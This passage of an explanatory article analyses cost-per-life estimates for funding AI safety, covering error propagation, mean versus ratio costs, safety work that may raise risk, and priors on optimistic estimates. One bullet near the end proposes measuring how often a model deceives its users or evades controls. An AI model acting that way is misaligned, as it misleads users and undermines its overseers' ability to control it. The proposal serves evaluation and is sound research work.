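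Some outcomes could also be worse than extinction. One commenter feared that the people who control superintelligence would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Under a simple count of life-years, 1,400 years of servitude would be a large gain. Bostrom's model can give years after the launch a different value from years before it, but he considers only cases where life gets better.

### Barnett's defence

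Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, defended the paper in the same discussion. He argued that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and that people on LessWrong avoid seriously weighing this harm. He also rejected the longtermist reply that possible future people outweigh everyone now alive because there are so many of them. He wrote that a view that treats the living as negligible is not worth taking seriously, and that he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for delay looks utilitarian but depends on underlying ethical assumptions that are not.

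A critic objected to the word "harm", arguing that someone whose factory gives people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure does not. Barnett replied that a government that forbids the research is more like someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient dies. The distinction matters for deciding who is to blame, but in a count of deaths, a person who dies for lack of a cure counts the same as a person killed by AI.

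Others pointed out that extinction would also kill the people alive today whom Barnett wanted to protect. He admitted that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. By the break-even rule, he is right if the risk is below about 0.76% and AI would end nearly all deaths. If the risk is 10%, a one-year delay that removed a tenth of that risk would save about 26 million more of today's people than it would let die, even if AI would have prevented every death during that year.

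## How errors in the inputs carry into the result

Most inputs to these estimates could be wrong by a large factor, and the errors multiply along with the inputs. Suppose a donor gives $1 million to AI safety and uses the doubling model, with three uncertain inputs:

- The risk of extinction is 1%, but could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.
- The field has spent $10 billion so far, but the relevant total could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion.
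- Each doubling of spending removes 0.5% of the remaining risk, but could remove anywhere from 0.05% to 5%.

The middle values save about 59 of the 8.2 billion people alive today, at $17,000 each. If all three inputs were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 1,000, but that is unlikely. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, each input follows a *lognormal* distribution (so it is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low), and the errors are unrelated. The 90% range for the result is then:

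Factor of uncertainty either way = 10^√3 ≈ 54

The $1 million therefore saves between 1 and 3,200 people. The mean is about 1,120, or 19 times the middle result, because a 54-fold error on the high side adds over 3,000 lives and one on the low side removes only 58. A few optimistic cases supply most of the mean:

| Cases | Share of the mean |
|---|---|
| Best 1% | 54% |
| Best 5% | 78% |
| Best 10% | 87% |
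| Worst 50% | less than 1% |

Dividing $1 million by the mean number of lives saved gives a cost of about $900 per life, well below the $4,000 a good charity needs to save one. At the middle values, AI safety costs four times as much per life as the charity. In the best 1% of cases, the $1 million donation saves at least 16,700 people, for less than $60 each. If those cases are impossible, the cost per life at the mean rises to about $1,900.

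Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, also found that rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value in a model that compares charities, animal welfare and existential risk. This was true even for fairly ordinary short-term projects. Some of these results were too extreme to fit on the model's charts.

Greater uncertainty can therefore make a project look better. If each input in the example were uncertain by a factor of three instead of ten, the cost at the mean would be about $8,600, and the charity would be cheaper. Less confidence in the inputs is enough to lower that cost to $900, without any good news about AI safety. This happens because the example treats the central values as medians. Few authors say whether their figures are medians or means, but if an author's 1% is already an average over everything they think possible, widening the range around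 it should not raise the result.

### When the errors are related

Multiplying the averages of several inputs gives the average result if the inputs are independent. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises Millett and Snyder-Beattie for multiplying separate estimates of how many catastrophes will happen and how many years of life each would destroy. A future with more catastrophes has fewer people left for each one to kill, so the two quantities are related. Thorstad also claims that the method works only if the product never varies. That condition is too strict, because the method works for independent inputs however much they vary.

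For people alive today, the more important relationship is between the size of the risk and how much safety work can reduce it. People who expect catastrophe often also think that research achieves little. If the logarithms of these two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the cost at the mean in the example rises from $900 to about $2,400. The correlation could also be positive, because a danger may be both large and easy to reduce if few people have worked on it. With a correlation of +0.5, the cost falls to about $330.

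The Rethink Priorities model draws its inputs independently, and its builders warn that correlations they left out could reverse its comparisons. A wide range around each input also doesn't account for inputs missing from the model. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model from structural uncertainty, which concerns how to build the model.

### Mean cost and cost at the mean

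Many authors enter ranges into a program that draws thousands of combinations, calculates the cost per life for each, and averages the results. This gives a different answer from dividing the money by the average number of lives saved. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a forum post, shows the difference with a $10,000 project that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The project saves 100 lives on average, and dividing $10,000 by 100 gives $100 per life. But the three possible costs per life are $10,000, $100 and about $50, which average about $3,400.

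The higher figure comes mostly from the case where the project saves one person. Failures also dominated NunoSempere's mean price per basis point. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)*, another forum post, gives the general rule that for positive quantities that vary, the average of 1/X is greater than 1 divided by the average of X. In the example of three uncertain inputs, the mean cost per life is about $320,000, more than 350 times the cost at the mean. If a project has any chance of saving nobody, its mean cost per life is infinite or undefined.

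Lewis's estimate has the same gap. His central inputs give about $4,000 per life-year, while the mean of his simulations is $9,200. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also gives an expected gain of about 330,000 life-years for $1 billion, or $3,000 each, which seems to use a slightly higher average for the risk removed. Lewis warns that the choice of distributions alone can change his results by a factor of about two.

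A donor who wants to save as many people as possible should use the $3,000 figure rather than the $9,200, because only the $3,000 shows how many life-years to expect from the money. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997) reached the same conclusion about medical spending in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*. They showed that dividing the mean cost by the mean effect follows from cost-effectiveness theory, while averaging the ratios is inconsistent and can lead to wasteful choices. For Lewis, the correction doesn't change the ranking, since $3,000 per life-year is still more than 40 times the cost per life-year of a charity that saves a child with 58 years left for $4,000.

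In the $10,000 example, each $10,000 would save 100 people in expectation, even if the project always saved the same unknown number of people. A reader argued that $3,400 is the right figure in that case, because repeating the project would not make up for a bad result. Repetition would not help with that, but it also would not change the expected number of people saved.

When a price is uncertain, dividing a budget by the average price underestimates how much the budget is expected to buy. Suppose one charity sells nets for $1 and another will charge either $0.50 or $1.50, with equal probability. The average price is the same, but $100 buys 100 nets from the first charity and an average of 133 from the second. To find the cost per life saved, a donor with a fixed sum should therefore first work out the expected number of lives it will save, then divide the sum by that number.

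### Safety work that raises the risk

These calculations assume that safety work helps or, at worst, does nothing. But it may do harm, as some readers of the career calculator argued, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. One of them preferred more theoretical work with no commercial use, and suspected that studying today's models takes researchers away from problems that only superintelligence will pose. Another thought that even worthless research does harm, because it distracts people and can make them believe the problem is nearly solved.

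Lost time can cancel a reduction in risk. Suppose a new method removes 0.1 percentage points of risk but brings powerful AI forward by a month. If the rest of the field would have removed one percentage point a year, losing that month adds back 0.083 points, so the net reduction is only 0.017 points. If the method brings AI forward by two months, it raises the risk by 0.067 points overall.

The Rethink Priorities model includes a chance of harm. According to a user who listed its defaults in 2026, a small AI project has a 96.4% chance of no effect, and 70% of the effects that do occur are good. The harm in the other 30% is, by default, 30% as large as the benefit would have been. In general:

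Expected effect = chance of any effect × (share good × benefit − share bad × harm)

Suppose a project would remove ten microdooms if it succeeded, which is within the model's default range of 1 to 55. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, success saves 82,000 people in expectation. The project has a 2.52% chance of benefit (3.6% × 0.7) and a 1.08% chance of harm (3.6% × 0.3).

| Size of the harm compared with the benefit | Expected lives saved | Change |
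|---|---|---|
| No harm | 2,070 | – |
| 30% as large (the default) | 1,800 | −13% |
| Equally large | 1,180 | −43% |
| Three times as large | −590 | harmful overall |

The high chance of no effect reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same proportion, so it can't change whether the result is positive or negative. If 70% of effects are good, a harmful effect has to be more than 2.3 times as large as a good one for the expected result to be negative.

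The defaults should not be treated as evidence, because staff at Rethink Priorities could not agree on the best values and told users to put "very little trust" in them. One commenter thought the effects were too small, especially for a larger default project that spends at least $8 billion for a roughly 3% chance of having any effect. A staff member replied that money alone may not solve the technical problems, that donors are unlikely to be needed if those problems are easy, and that getting companies or governments to adopt a solution would also be hard.

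Effects this rare are also hard to estimate by simulation. In the ten-microdoom example, the project would prevent extinction in about one in four million simulated futures, so the model's standard run of 150,000 would usually include no such case. When Rethink Priorities also counted a long future, the average changed between positive and negative from run to run and stabilized only after billions of simulations. Multiplying the probabilities directly, as in the table, avoids this problem.

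Funding many projects doesn't remove the risk of harm if they all depend on the same mistaken belief. If research that makes models more useful speeds up AI too much, a hundred grants for it will all do harm. Funding different kinds of work gives more protection. One critic advised people not to start a career in AI safety until they can explain why past work did harm and how theirs will avoid it.

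### Why the best-looking estimate may be wrong

If someone compares rough cost estimates for many projects and picks the cheapest project, its estimate will often be far too low. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should therefore not take such estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. He said donors should combine each estimate with what they already believe about similar projects, and give it less weight when the evidence behind it is weaker. He had found that the more closely GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unjustified optimism it found.

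The size of the correction depends on how much projects really differ. With the spreads measured on a logarithmic scale:

Weight on the estimate = variance among projects ÷ (variance among projects + variance of the estimate's error)

Suppose a typical project saves a life for $100,000. An analyst estimates that an AI project saves a life for $100, uncertain by a factor of 54 either way, and that a charity saves one for $4,000, uncertain by a factor of three. The next table gives the cost at the mean after combining each estimate with this prior belief.

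| How far most projects lie from $100,000 | AI project | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 times either way | $8,500 | $6,100 |
| Up to 100 times either way | $360 | $3,900 |

In the first row, the AI estimate gets a weight of 25%, and the charity is the better buy. In the second row, its weight is 57%, and the AI project is the better buy by a wide margin. Karnofsky's objection is a good reason to distrust the $100 estimate, but it doesn't show that the charity is better. A supporter of AI safety can reply that projects should differ enormously, because a small fall in a risk to everyone can save far more people than any programme limited to a few villages. Karnofsky thought that people could rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit formula, because, as the table illustrates, the answer depends on how widely projects differ, which nobody has measured.

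### Trials and judgement

Unlike charity estimates, which rest on trials, AI estimates rest almost entirely on judgement. In the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, wrote in 2025 that AI changes too quickly for GiveWell's approach. Some studies GiveWell uses took longer to complete than most of the AI safety field has existed. A line of research can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.

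Weak evidence justifies a larger correction, but not assuming that the effect is zero. A donor who refuses to fund anything without a trial will miss projects that no trial could test. Another participant in the discussion agreed that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour and that readers would disagree about every input, but still thought people should publish more rough estimates. One suggestion was to calculate a separate result for each set of beliefs about AI. This would at least show donors which belief their choice depends on.

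Authors may also reach the conclusion they already held. Most of these estimates come from people who cared about existential risk beforehand, and every input leaves them room to choose a favorable value. Lewis wrote that "we should be suspicious" if reducing extinction risk turned out to be the most cost-effective option both for people who ignore future generations and for those who count them, a result that would be convenient for his movement.

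But the coincidence is less surprising if the catastrophe is likely and close, because the event that would prevent future generations from existing would also kill the people alive today. By Lewis's own figures, reducing extinction risk was not the most cost-effective option. The student who published the career calculator deliberately chose sceptical inputs, and its worst mistake made AI safety look less valuable. Sceptics also choose inputs. Having someone who expects the opposite result choose the inputs before anyone sees the answer is a better safeguard than guessing at people's motives.

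### Very small probabilities

Scott Alexander doubted that anyone could calculate such small changes in risk. Thorstad cites Monton and Smith among the philosophers who reject gambles with tiny chances of enormous benefits even when the probabilities are known.

A rule against small probabilities can give different answers for a programme and for its parts. Suppose a donor ignores any reduction in risk below one in 10,000. The donor would approve a $3 billion programme that reduces risk by two in 10,000, but reject each of the 3,000 grants of $1 million that make it up. This inconsistency is a good reason to reject the rule, but it doesn't make small probabilities easier to estimate. Dividing the programme's effect by 3,000 gives only the average effect per grant, and a particular grant could be useless or harmful.

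An input that looks small can also involve a very large claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of cutting the risk of extinction over the next billion years by one in a hundred million. Thorstad points out that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Estimates for people alive today avoid this problem because they cover only those people's lifetimes.

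### What evidence could narrow the range

In the example with three uncertain inputs, learning any one of them exactly would reduce the uncertainty in the result from a factor of 54 either way to a factor of 26. The effect of safety work is the hardest to learn, because nobody can observe how likely a catastrophe would have been without it. But people could measure some of the steps that lead to it:

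- Training programmes could fill their last few places by lottery and follow everyone who entered. The difference in later research output would show how much a place adds, and how many of the losers find other useful work.
- AI companies could test the same model with and without a method that donors had paid for, and report how often it deceived its users or evaded controls. They could also report how much the method helped sales, which bears on whether the work speeds up AI.
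- Historians of the field could check how often a company's own researchers found the same method, and how much later. A delay of two months would mean that the donation bought far less than a delay of five years.
- Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without a specified programme. Nobody can score both forecasts, but forecasters could also predict whether companies will adopt the programme's methods, and those predictions can be checked.

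None of these would show whether a method that works on today's models will work on a superintelligence, so that question would still require judgement.

Evidence about the best cases would be especially useful, because they account for so much of the mean. NunoSempere thought that the field had removed at most two percentage points of risk. If that limit also applies to the first $10 billion of spending, the average $1 million removes at most two microdooms, saving at most 16,400 people alive today. With diminishing returns, the next $1 million removes no more risk than the average. The limit excludes almost exactly the best 1% of cases in the example, which roughly doubles the cost at the mean, from $900 to $1,900 per life.
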